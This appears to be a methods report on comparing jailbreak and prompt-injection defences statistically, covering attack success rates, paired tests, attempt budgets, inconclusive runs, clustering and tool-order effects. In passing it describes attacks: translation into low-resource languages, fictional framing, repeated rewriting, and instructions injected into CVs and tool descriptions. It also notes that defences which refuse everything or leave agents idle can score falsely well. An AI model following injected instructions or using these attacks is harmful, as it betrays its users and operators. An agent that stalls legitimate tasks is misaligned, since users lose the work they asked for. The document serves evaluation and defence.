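# Comparing AI safety defences statistically across many evaluation settings

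## What is measured when safety defences are compared

Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, restrict what their models will write or do, and attackers try to get round the restrictions. A defence is any measure meant to stop such attacks, such as extra training, a warning in the model's instructions, a filter on its inputs or outputs, or a system design that limits the damage. Researchers who propose a defence usually attack the defended model many times, count how often the attacks succeed, and compare the result with those for other defences. Judging whether a difference between two such counts is meaningful requires statistics.

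Most of these studies deal with one of two kinds of attack, jailbreaks or prompt injections. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attempt by the model's own user to get round the restrictions on its output, such as its refusal of dangerous requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in untrusted text that an application passes to the model along with its own prompt. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview.

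### From one prompt to a success rate

A jailbreak test starts from a benchmark, a fixed collection of requests that a model should refuse. One request in the benchmark AdvBench asks for a letter to someone's employer, full of false accusations, to ruin that person's reputation. An attack changes the request so that the model is less likely to refuse. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one of which translates the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translates the reply back. The tester then sends the altered request to the model, with the defence in place if one is being tested. The defence may block the request, change it, or screen the reply.

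Whatever comes out goes to a judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. The judge returns a verdict of success or failure for the attack. For the letter to the employer, one final reply merely restated the request in English, apparently because the model took translation to be its task. A reply like that contains no refusal, so a rule that looks only for refusal phrases counts it as a success, while a judge that asks whether the reply would help anyone does not. (Over 150 pairs of request and model, the translation attack scored 96.0% with the phrase rule and 2.7% with a language model applying stricter criteria, so errors by the judge need a treatment of their own.)

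The attack success rate, or ASR, is the number of successes divided by the number of test cases. Twelve successes in 100 cases make an ASR of 12%, and a lower ASR is better for the defence. If the attack is allowed several attempts at one request, the case usually counts as a success if any attempt succeeds. Prompt injection tests work the same way, except that each case is an ordinary task with a planted instruction, and the judge checks whether the model followed that instruction. An ASR is therefore specific to a combination of target model, attack and benchmark, called a "setting" in this report.

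### What readers take from a results table

Papers on defences tend to report ASRs in a table with a row for each defence and a column for each setting. The table below shows six rows and five of the nine attacks from *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, which are filters outside the model. The target is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. "Input" and "output" show whether the guardrail checks the request or the reply, and the number of test cases is under each attack's name.

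| ASR in % | Manual jailbreaks (1,000) | GCG (100) | LLM-Fuzzer (100) | ActorAttack (600) | X-Teaming (100) | Average of all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 7.8 | 13.0 | 49.0 | 22.7 | 91.0 | 23.7 |
| SmoothLLM | 11.5 | 2.0 | 50.0 | 89.3 | 85.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama Guard (input) | 6.2 | 10.0 | 45.0 | 22.0 | 91.0 | 22.7 |
| WildGuard (input) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 96.0 | 14.3 |
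| GuardReasoner (output) | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 95.0 | 14.1 |
| GuardReasoner (input) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 92.0 | 13.5 |

Readers draw three kinds of claim from such a table: that a defence beats no defence (GuardReasoner on inputs lowers the average from 23.7% to 13.5%), that one defence beats another (WildGuard does better than Llama Guard), and that one defence is the best overall. Wang and colleagues call GuardReasoner on inputs the best overall because its average is the lowest, 0.8 percentage points below WildGuard's. *PIArena* (2026), an evaluation platform, presents results on prompt injection in the same layout, crossing eight defences and a no-defence column with a range of datasets and attacks.

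The gaps in the table range from under one point to more than seventy. Some would surely reappear in a repeat with a different hundred requests, and others might vanish or change sign, but the ASRs alone are not enough to tell which.

### When a gap could be luck

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a larger, unseen population of similar questions. Evaluators mainly want to know how the defence would do on that wider population, and the ASR measured on these 100 requests is an estimate of that.

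Suppose two defences, A and B, face the same 100 prompts, and an attack succeeds on 20 of them against A and 12 against B. The null hypothesis is that A and B are equally good over the whole population and the observed gap is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is below 0.05. From the two totals alone, p is about 0.12, meaning that two equally good defences would show a gap of eight points or more, in either direction, about one time in eight.

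A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range of values. It is calculated from the standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For a rate p measured on n independent cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, and if the method is valid, such intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The interval for the gain of B over A runs from about −2 to +18 points, so the data are compatible both with no gain and with a gain twice the measured one.

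That calculation leaves out which prompts beat which defence, which the experimenter knows. Suppose 10 prompts beat both defences, 10 beat only A, 2 beat only B and 78 beat neither. The 88 prompts that had the same outcome against both defences favour neither. If the defences were equally good, each of the other 12 would be as likely to beat A as B, like a fair coin toss, and a split of 10 to 2 or more lopsided would occur only about 4% of the time. So p is now 0.04, and the interval for the gain shrinks to between 1 and 15 points. This is called a paired comparison because both defences are tested on the same cases and their outcomes are compared case by case.

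Pairing does not always help this much. If only 3 prompts had got past both defences, 17 would have got past A alone and 9 past B alone. The two ASRs in the published table would be the same, but p would be 0.17. Prompts that are hard for one system do tend to be hard for another, though, which is why Miller calls the gain in precision "free" and recommends pairing wherever it is practical. The match is weaker for attacks such as TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming, which write new prompts in response to each guardrail. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, two guardrails attacked with X-Teaming therefore face the same underlying request but different text.

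Power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the true rates were 20% and 12%, a comparison of totals from 100 prompts per defence would reach significance only about one time in three. To reach the customary 80% power, the experimenter would need roughly 330 prompts per defence, or about 140 if the paired outcomes followed the pattern in the example with 10 shared failures. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed. Under the assumptions Miller uses in an illustration, detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions. A non-significant result from a small test is therefore weak evidence that two defences are equal.

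### How many prompts the field uses

*Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of common jailbreak benchmarks at 100 to 500 harmful prompts. JailbreakBench has 100, StrongREJECT 313, HarmBench 400, and AdvBench, slightly above that range, 520. Researchers often use only a subset to save computing time, and the paper lists evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. Nguyen and colleagues still used only 50 AdvBench requests in October 2026, and *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark published a month later, has 90 cases.

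When an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the measured ASR is 50%, and Beyer and colleagues compute a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for the true rate. This interval does not account for randomness in the model's replies. At the same measured ASR, the margin is about 14 points either way with 50 prompts and more than 4 points with 500.

The same paper also makes a case for small samples. A strong attack can need hundreds of thousands of model computations for each prompt, and a large effect is visible even in a small sample. The guardrail table, with about 2,500 cases per row, shows how much the size of the effect matters. If the cases are treated as independent and unpaired, the 10-point gain of GuardReasoner on inputs over no guardrail is more than nine times its standard error, while its 0.8-point lead over WildGuard has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The case-by-case outcomes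 might make the second comparison more precise, but the printed figures are not enough to support calling GuardReasoner "best overall".

Zeros deserve particular care. GuardReasoner on inputs let through none of the 100 GCG attacks, and the formula for the standard error then gives exactly zero, as if the rate were known perfectly. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, avoids the usual formula for this reason: it performs poorly for rates near 0 or 1. A sound limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be before a clean sheet became implausible. With a true rate p, the chance of no success in 100 independent cases is (1 − p)^100. That chance falls to 2.5%, the share that a two-sided 95% interval leaves on each side, when

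p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.036.

Zero successes in 100 cases still leave an upper limit of about 3.6% on the true success rate. The limit rises to 7.1% with 50 cases and 8.8% with 40. WildGuard's 2 successes in 100 under the same attack are consistent with a true rate equal to GuardReasoner's.

The problem also occurs away from the extremes. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a comparison at a sample size of 100 in which nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual formula for large samples.

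### Noise and bias

All of this concerns noise, the variation in results that comes from the choice of prompts in the benchmark and from differences between repeated runs of the same test. More data reduces noise, but slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

Bias pushes the measured rate in one direction, however much data the experimenter collects. Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 2 with 100 HarmBench prompts and reached an ASR of 91%. When their code mishandled a single whitespace token that belongs at the start of the model's reply, the ASR was 63%. A laboratory that ran the faulty code on 10,000 prompts would report an ASR near 63% with a very narrow interval, and would overstate the model's robustness. A defence also looks stronger than it is when it has been trained on prompts that resemble the test set, or when the judge misclassifies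 its particular style of reply.

A bias that lowers both defences' ASRs by the same amount does not change the difference between them. A bias that favours one defence produces a false gap that no significance test can distinguish from a real one, and a larger benchmark only makes that gap look more certain. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for a gap, but faulty code, leaked training data or a lenient judge could still explain it.

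Papers have been slow to account for even the noise in their results. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such comparisons, criticises the literature for largely treating noisy estimates as fixed measurements. Some recent work on attacks against AI agents is more careful. *Beyond Instruction Override* gives an interval for each defence's paired difference from no defence. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on an agent's memory, finds that the intervals for lightweight defences with small effects often overlap substantially with those for no defence, and concludes that there is limited evidence of any consistent improvement. (Overlap is a rough guide. In the example of A and B, the separate intervals of about 13% to 29% and 7% to 20% overlap widely, but the paired test finds a difference.) *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that use tools, reports its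 main results without intervals but explicitly avoids claiming that any of the differences are significant.

Most published tables include neither the intervals nor the disclaimer. This leaves open which places in a ranking of defences reflect more than noise, and how many of the gains already reported in papers would pass a proper test.

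## Choosing the quantity and the unit of comparison

Before testing whether two attack success rates (ASRs) differ by more than noise, an experimenter has to decide what each should estimate. An ASR of 40% might mean that 40% of single attempts succeeded, or that at least one attempt in fifty succeeded for 40% of the requests. A model with the second result is much harder to attack than a model with the first.

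Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, begin with the estimand, the quantity that a measured rate is meant to estimate. For a jailbreak test, they define it by a criterion for success, a population of harmful requests and the conditions of the attack, such as how many attempts the attacker gets. They argue that comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if two conditions hold. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the two estimands. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. This condition fails if many of the "harmful" requests are harmless, or if the judge makes more mistakes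 on one defence's replies than on the other's.

### How many attempts make one success

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two attacks on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. They generated one reply per request for GCG. For their own attack, they generated eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392 replies for the judge. The 89% is therefore roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 replies succeeded, while the 31% is the share for which the only reply generated succeeded.

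If every attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98. A request that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will therefore almost always count as a success. Even at p = 0.001, the chance is 32%.

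Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests but drew 49 replies under each of the 49 settings. The one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% under all but the most random settings, while the best-of-49 ASR climbed as the sampling became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and even a small chance often produces at least one success in 49 attempts.

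The same mechanism can reverse a ranking of defences. Suppose that under defence A every request has a 2% chance of success on each attempt, while under defence B one request in ten succeeds on 90% of attempts and the rest never do.

| Attempts per request | ASR under A | ASR under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 9.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.0% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

A is better against someone who tries once, but B is better against someone who keeps trying. Calculating the bottom row from the top row requires knowing how the chances vary across requests.

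Nguyen and colleagues saw a reversal of this kind between two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. Rewriting, which repeatedly rephrases a request, succeeded on 64% of 50 requests, and DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario, succeeded on 32%. Rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had a single reply. When each attack was allowed at most five replies, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Rewriting also went from five starting points to one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer starting points from that of fewer replies. The researchers ran each version only once and don't claim that the result is statistically significant, but the difference between the two attacks shifted by 82 points, which is hard to attribute to chance even with 50 requests. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn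 attacks, finds that some attacks depend heavily on how much searching they are allowed, while others, such as Crescendo, are fairly stable.

A fair test of a defence gives the defended and undefended models the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fifty times each, with very random sampling. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. Chu and colleagues, who wrote the requests, had reported 31% with one reply each. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in their survey reached 88% with about fifty attempts, under a somewhat different judge, so most of its apparent advantage over plain requests may come from repetition. An experimenter who allowed fifty attempts against a defended model but only one against the undefended model could easily conclude that the defence did harm.

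Some evaluators ask for the opposite of "at least one". Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) count a jailbreak only if all k repeated evaluations return a harmful verdict, which has probability p^k when the evaluations are independent. When they raised k from 1 to 10, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 points in all eleven combinations of attack, target and judge that they tried. PAIR, in which one model refines prompts against another, fell from 96% to 80%, but the order of the attacks did not change. The decline vanished when they removed the randomness from the judge, so in this experiment the stricter rule mainly filtered out wavering verdicts. (The paper gives the number of test prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another, which makes the precision of these figures hard to assess.)

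The choice between the rules depends on the claim. "At least one" suits most claims about safety, because someone who wants dangerous instructions needs only one usable reply. "All k" suits claims about reliability, including the reliability of a defence. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark for systems of several agents, estimates the chance that k trials all succeed from c successes in n trials as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If a defence held in 8 of 10 trials on a task, the estimated chance that it holds in three trials running is 56/120, or 47%, so the estimated ASR with three attempts is 53%. With ten independent attempts recorded per request, an experimenter can report the ASR for any budget of up to ten attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the budgets before the evaluation and reporting the results for all of them,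 so that nobody can pick the most flattering budget afterwards.

Results from several attacks can also be combined in more than one way. If nine attacks each succeed on a different ten of 100 requests, the best single attack has an ASR of 10%, but for 90% of the requests, at least one attack succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues found both quantities called "Top-1" in the literature.

Even a well-defined rate can mislead if some of the requests are not actually harmful. The 160 requests by Chu and colleagues include ten about political activities that were supposed to violate OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read these ten closely and concluded that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. On such requests, a defence that refuses everything gets a perfect ASR and so scores better than one that correctly answers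 the harmless ones.

### What a low ASR can hide

Agents that use tools add another problem, because an attack on an agent also fails when the agent does nothing. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied 400 cases from Agent Security Bench. Each case offers the agent an extra tool whose description contains an injected instruction, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls that tool. One defence, which wraps a warning around the user's task, lowered the attack success rate on Mistral-Nemo-12B by 26 percentage points, the largest effect in the study. It stopped 110 attacks that had succeeded without it, but in 76 of those cases (69%) the agent only wrote out a plan in text and made no tool calls.

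The table below gives results for this defence and for delimiters, which mark where the user's task begins and ends. Each arrow points from the undefended agent's result to the defended agent's. No attack on this benchmark can succeed without a tool call, so the last column is the product of the other two.

| Agent and defence | Cases with a tool call | ASR among those cases | ASR over all cases |
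|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, warning | 94.6% → 40.8% | 32.8% → 11.9% | 31.0% → 4.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters | 80.8% → 44.2% | 24.5% → 26.0% | 19.8% → 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, delimiters | 50.2% → 82.5% | 19.4% → 33.6% | 9.8% → 27.8% |

If the warning had only made Mistral-Nemo-12B less active, its ASR would have fallen to about 13% (0.408 × 32.8%). It fell to 4.9%, which suggests that the agent also resisted attacks better when it did act. On Qwen3.5-9B, delimiters cut the ASR by eight percentage points, entirely by making the agent less active. On Qwen3-8B, they made the agent more active and easier to attack.

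The ASR among acting cases can mislead because the defence changes which cases it includes. If a defended agent makes no tool calls on the tasks where it would have been most vulnerable, the rate falls even though the agent resists attacks no better than before. The rate should therefore be reported with the share of cases with a tool call and the success rate on the user's own tasks. Under the warning, Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on those tasks fell from 50.5% to 17.0%. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly calls a defence impractical if it stops 95% of attacks but also blocks 40% of legitimate actions, and says most published evaluations omit the false-alarm rate.

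Broken runs can look even safer than passive agents. Agent Security Bench has only two verdicts, so it scores a crash as a failed attack. Bounite and Iklassov mistakenly launched four runs with software that sent messages in a format two of the models do not accept. The server rejected all 400 requests in each run, and the benchmark reported an ASR of 0%.

A partial failure is harder to notice. In one run of the delimiter defence on Mistral-Nemo-12B, the server rejected 71 of the 400 requests. The benchmark reported an ASR of 30.0%, about the same as the 30.5% without the defence, but the attack had succeeded in 120 of the 329 cases that reached the model, or 36.5%. The ASR over all 400 could be from 30.0% to 47.8%, depending on how the 71 rejected cases would have turned out. The defence raised the ASR from 30.3% to 35.6% on the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, both with and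 without the defence.

Bounite and Iklassov recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for server errors, rejected requests, crashes and replies cut off before any action, and they report the inconclusive share next to every ASR. If the agent ran normally but made no tool call, the attack still counts as failed, because the experimenter observed the agent's behaviour. Other benchmarks should adopt the same rule and also report the ASR among cases in which the agent acted. When the inconclusive share is more than a percentage point or two, they should also give the range of ASRs between counting all inconclusive cases as failed attacks and counting them all as successful ones.

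Some attacks never reach the agent. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a prompt-injection benchmark whose software inserted the malicious text only if a free-text label matched one of four fixed strings. The label did not match for 39 of the 43 attacks, so the agent never saw the malicious text, but the benchmark still counted each case as a trial. Shaw's corrected software will not start unless every injected text is in a document that the agent must read to do its task. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), a study of web agents, treats a low ASR as evidence of robustness only if most trials exposed the agent to the attack. It labels a trial inconclusive if the agent was not exposed to the attack and gave no security warning.

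That rule needs an exception for defences that work by keeping the attack away from the model. If a filter deletes the injected text, the filter prevented the exposure, and that should count in its favour. To apply the exception, the experimenter has to record which part of the system stopped each attack. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) proposes four outcomes instead of two, to separate attacks that the model refused from those that the surrounding software intercepted.

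### Which population a claim covers

Once each case has a sound verdict, the experimenter still has to decide how many independent pieces of evidence the verdicts provide. A test of two defences on 100 prompts, with nine attacks, three target models and five runs of each combination, would yield 13,500 verdicts per defence, but the effective sample size depends on the claim being tested.

| Treated as a sample | Number | Question about the gain |
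|---|---|---|
| Runs | 5 | Would it reappear in a repeat of the same test? |
| Prompts or tasks | 100 | Would it hold for other requests of this kind? |
| Attacks | 9 | Would it hold against other attacks? |
| Target models | 3 | Would it hold on other models? |

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes the unit of observation, a single reply, from the unit of analysis, the level at which the researcher draws conclusions. Treating replies that share a prompt or a model as independent is an error called pseudoreplication. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how training can make models behave harmfully, avoids this error by counting each prompt, with all its paraphrases and all the replies to them, as one unit. This reduces 195 rows of data to 75 units in one measurement. In another,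 counting rows would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

The most common version in jailbreak research is to count 100 prompts under nine attacks as 900 observations. A request that the model is almost willing to answer will tend to succeed under many of the attacks, and a request that it firmly refuses will succeed under few. Nine verdicts on one request therefore carry less information than nine verdicts on nine requests. Survey statisticians measure the loss with Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to such evaluations:

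design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of verdicts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same prompt, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. If ρ is 0.3 and there are nine attacks, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4, so the 900 verdicts give about the same precision as 265 independent ones. At an ASR of 20%, the standard error rises from 1.3 percentage points to 2.5. If ρ were 1, nine attacks would give no more precision than one, and the effective sample size would be 100.

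The experimenter can calculate the standard error of the gain without knowing ρ. For each prompt, they average the nine outcomes under each defence and subtract one average from the other. The standard deviation of the 100 differences, divided by √100, is the standard error. A cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts, gives much the same result. The penalty is often smaller for a gain than for a single ASR, because the comparison is paired.

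Prompts can themselves belong to larger groups. The 400 cases of Agent Security Bench come from only ten scenarios, such as a financial analyst or a medical adviser, with 40 attack tools in each. Bounite and Iklassov tested whether the ASR changes when the software lists the agent's tools in alphabetical or in reverse order. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33 attacks succeeded only in alphabetical order and 7 only in reverse. The p-value was 0.0002 with the case as the unit but 0.41 with the scenario as the unit, since the ASR was higher in six scenarios and lower in two. For Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was almost three times as large and was significant with either unit. The Mistral-Nemo result is therefore good evidence that tool order matters in these ten scenarios, but weak evidence that it would matter in a new one.

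Generalising to new attacks is even harder. In the guardrail tests by Wang and colleagues, GuardReasoner's gain over no guardrail was more than nine times its standard error when each case was counted separately. Against the five attacks listed earlier, its gains were 7.8, 13.0, 48.0, 8.4 and −1.0 points. The mean is 15.2 and the standard deviation is 19.0, so the standard error is 19.0/√5 = 8.5 points. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from −8 to 39 points. Testing more prompts would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between attacks. The calculation is rough, since one large value dominates and the five attacks were not a random sample, but it supports a much weaker claim than counting each case separately does.

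The usual clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the customary minimum. With 11 to 20 models as the clusters, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% actually have a rate of 8% to 12%. Many evaluations have far fewer than 50 clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the problems in a test set often come from only two to ten sources.

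No formula accounts for an attacker who studies the defence and designs an attack against it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* reports that most evaluations of agents use a fixed attack strategy, and defences typically do worse when the attacker can adapt. Most studies should treat the attacks and target models as fixed, name them in the claim, and generalise only to other prompts.

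### What to write down before the runs

All of these choices can change the result, and an experimenter who makes them after seeing the data can pick the version that favours a particular defence. Bounite and Iklassov faced this risk when studying a small effect. A defence that repeats the user's task after every tool result had lowered the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points in one comparison and by 1.8 in another. Before collecting new data, they wrote down which runs and test they would use, and that a lower average ASR with an adjusted p-value below 0.05 would count as confirmation. In the new runs, the average ASR fell by 4.8 points (p = 0.016).

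For a comparison of jailbreak defences A and B, such a note might contain the following.

- The claim covers requests like the 100 in the test set, the nine named attacks and one named version of the target model.
- An attack succeeds on a request if the named judge marks at least one of 25 replies as harmful. The paper will also give the ASR for 1 and 5 replies.
- Defence A, defence B and the undefended model face the same requests, with the same number of attempts and the same rule for stopping early.
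- A block or refusal by the defence is a failed attack. After a server error or a crash, the experimenter reruns the case once, and a second failure makes it inconclusive.
- The main result is the mean of 100 per-request differences, each averaged over the nine attacks.
- Both defences also receive 100 harmless requests, and the paper will report how many of these each one blocks.

For agents, the note would also report the share of cases with a tool call, the ASR among those cases, and a check that every injected text reaches the agent or the filter under test. The experimenter should also save the outcome of each attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

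## Measuring how much results vary between runs

Before testing a defence, an experimenter can measure the noise in an evaluation by running the undefended system twice. The agent, the attacks and the test cases are the same both times, so every difference between the two sets of verdicts is noise. The change in the attack success rate (ASR) and the share of cases whose verdict changed (called I below) are both worth recording. This share is never smaller than the change in the ASR, and it is often several times larger.

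Bounite and Iklassov compared repeated runs on the 400 cases of Agent Security Bench, using seven agents built on open-weight models. Their server handled one request at a time and always took the model's most probable next token. Under these conditions, an exact repeat changed no verdicts. They then changed only Python's hash seed, which is unrelated to the agent, the attack or any defence. Up to 17% of an agent's verdicts changed, while its attack success rate (ASR) moved by at most 5 percentage points.

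### How a seed reaches the verdict

In one of the 400 cases, the agent acts as a psychological counsellor. It has two harmless tools and a third, DiagnosisManipulation, which belongs to the attacker. The attack on Llama-3.1-8B failed with one seed, which put the attacker's tool last in the list, and succeeded with another, which put it first.

The benchmark's code collects the tool names in a Python set, which has no fixed order. The order in which Python goes through the names depends on the hash seed, and Python picks a new seed each time it starts. The tool order therefore changes from run to run unless the user sets the seed.

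Differences in tool order seem to explain all the changes in verdict between seeds. Each of 20,770 comparisons ran the same case under two seeds. In 5,439 of them, both seeds happened to produce the same tool order, and the verdict never changed. It changed in 1,313 of the other 15,331. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that lists its tools in a fixed order, a new seed changed none of 397 verdicts.

The table shows the effect of the seed on each agent, and the effect of sorting the tool list in alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order.

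| Agent | Verdicts changed between two seeds (average) | Range of ASR across seeds (points) | ASR, reverse-sorted → sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 5.0 | 29.5% → 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.0% | 1.8 | 18.8% → 25.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.1% | 2.5 | 29.1% → 35.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.0% | 2.5 | 8.2% → 10.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 1.8 | 60.2% → 62.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.5% | 1.5 | 21.2% → 20.5% |
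| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 1.5 | 11.0% → 9.0% |

### From changed verdicts to the noise in the ASR

The ASR changes so little between seeds because changes in opposite directions cancel. If b attacks succeed only in the first run and c only in the second, the ASR changes by (b − c)/n, while I is (b + c)/n. Gemma-3-27B's verdicts changed in 28 cases (7.0%) between two of its seeds, but its ASR was 8.2% both times. Of the 33 attacks that succeeded in the first run, 14 failed in the second, and 14 others succeeded only in the second. Someone comparing only the ASRs would miss these changes, and someone comparing individual cases could credit a defence with stopping 14 attacks that a change of seed would have stopped anyway.

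I also shows how noisy the ASR itself is. Suppose that case c succeeds with probability p_c in a randomly chosen run. Two independent runs disagree on it if the attack succeeds in the first and fails in the second, or the reverse, which has probability 2p_c(1 − p_c). Averaged over the n cases, the expected share of disagreements is

I = (2/n) Σ p_c(1 − p_c).

A verdict that is 1 with probability p_c and otherwise 0 has variance p_c(1 − p_c). The ASR is the sum of n verdicts divided by n. If the cases vary independently of each other, its variance in a single run is therefore (1/n²) Σ p_c(1 − p_c). By the first formula the sum equals nI/2, so the variance is I/(2n). Averaging over K independent runs divides it by K:

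Var = I/(2nK).

For Llama-3.1-8B, two runs with independently shuffled tool lists disagreed on 13.6% of the 400 cases. The variance for one run is 0.136/800 = 0.00017, so the standard deviation is 1.3 percentage points for one run and about 0.5 points for an average over eight runs.

Defended runs also vary, so the variance of the difference between a defended and an undefended run is the sum of their variances. If the defended agent is about as variable as the undefended one, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, which is large enough to hide a small effect. Two comparisons of the defence that repeats the user's task differed only in the hash seed, but they gave conflicting estimates of 4.5 and 1.8 points.

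### When one seed moves many cases together

The formula assumes that cases vary independently, but a hash seed breaks that assumption because it sets the order of every tool list in the run. The 40 cases in each scenario share two harmless tools, so a seed that puts those tools late in one list probably does so in many of the others. Successes in different cases then tend to rise and fall together, so their variation cancels out less.

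Bounite and Iklassov checked the formula against repeated runs of their undefended agents. On average over the seven agents, the variance of the ASR between seeds was 1.7 times the prediction. In simulations with independent cases, a ratio that high came up only 1.6% of the time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 1.3 points, but the observed standard deviation was 2.1 points.

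Their remedy is to shuffle each case's tools separately, using a random key that the experimenter draws and records. After this, the hash seed no longer changed any verdict for any of the seven agents. Different keys still gave different verdicts, because the model has to receive the tools in some order, but each case now had its own independent shuffle. The variance fell to 0.9 times the prediction.

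Comparing a system with itself is also a way to check a significance test, since every significant result is a false positive. Among 52 pairs of undefended runs that differed only in the seed, the coin-toss test from the example of defences A and B gave 3 significant differences at the 5% level, about the number expected by chance. Many of the pairs share a run, so this is weak evidence that the test is sound.

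### Choices that a rerun never varies

Sorting a list whose order varies makes reruns agree, but the choice of sorting rule can change the ASR much more than the seed does. With the list in reverse order, 118 attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 193 in normal order, a difference of 18.8 percentage points. Of the 93 verdicts that changed, 84 changed in the same direction, so few of the changes cancelled out.

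The sorting rule matters because all 400 attacker tools have names like DiagnosisManipulation, while the harmless tools have lower-case names with underscores. Computers usually sort capitals before lower-case letters, so sorting puts the attacker's tool first in every case and reverse sorting puts it last. Some agents favour the first tool in a list, but for four of the seven, the sorting rule changed the attack success rate by at most 2.5 points. The rule can therefore change how agents compare. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B were 0.4 points apart under reverse sorting and 12.6 points apart under normal sorting.

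Fixing the seed has the same weakness as sorting. Everyone who uses seed 0 on the same server gets the same 400 verdicts, which makes the result repeatable and helps to find bugs. But seed 0 is only one of very many possible draws, and repeating it reveals nothing more about the others. A representative figure has to average over the possible orders. Over twelve random keys, the mean ASR of Llama-3.1-8B was 38.1%, about midway between the two sorted results. If the attacker can choose where the tool appears, the relevant ASR is instead the 48.2% with the tool in first place.

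Order can also affect a defence's decisions. Some systems use a language model as a gate that allows or blocks each action an agent proposes, or refers it to the user. Bounite and Iklassov gave seven such gates the same evidence in different orders. Six changed their decision on 17% to 91% of the 98 proposed actions. The most stable, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%. Whoever submits the request also chooses the order of the evidence, so testing a gate under only one order may overstate the protection it gives.

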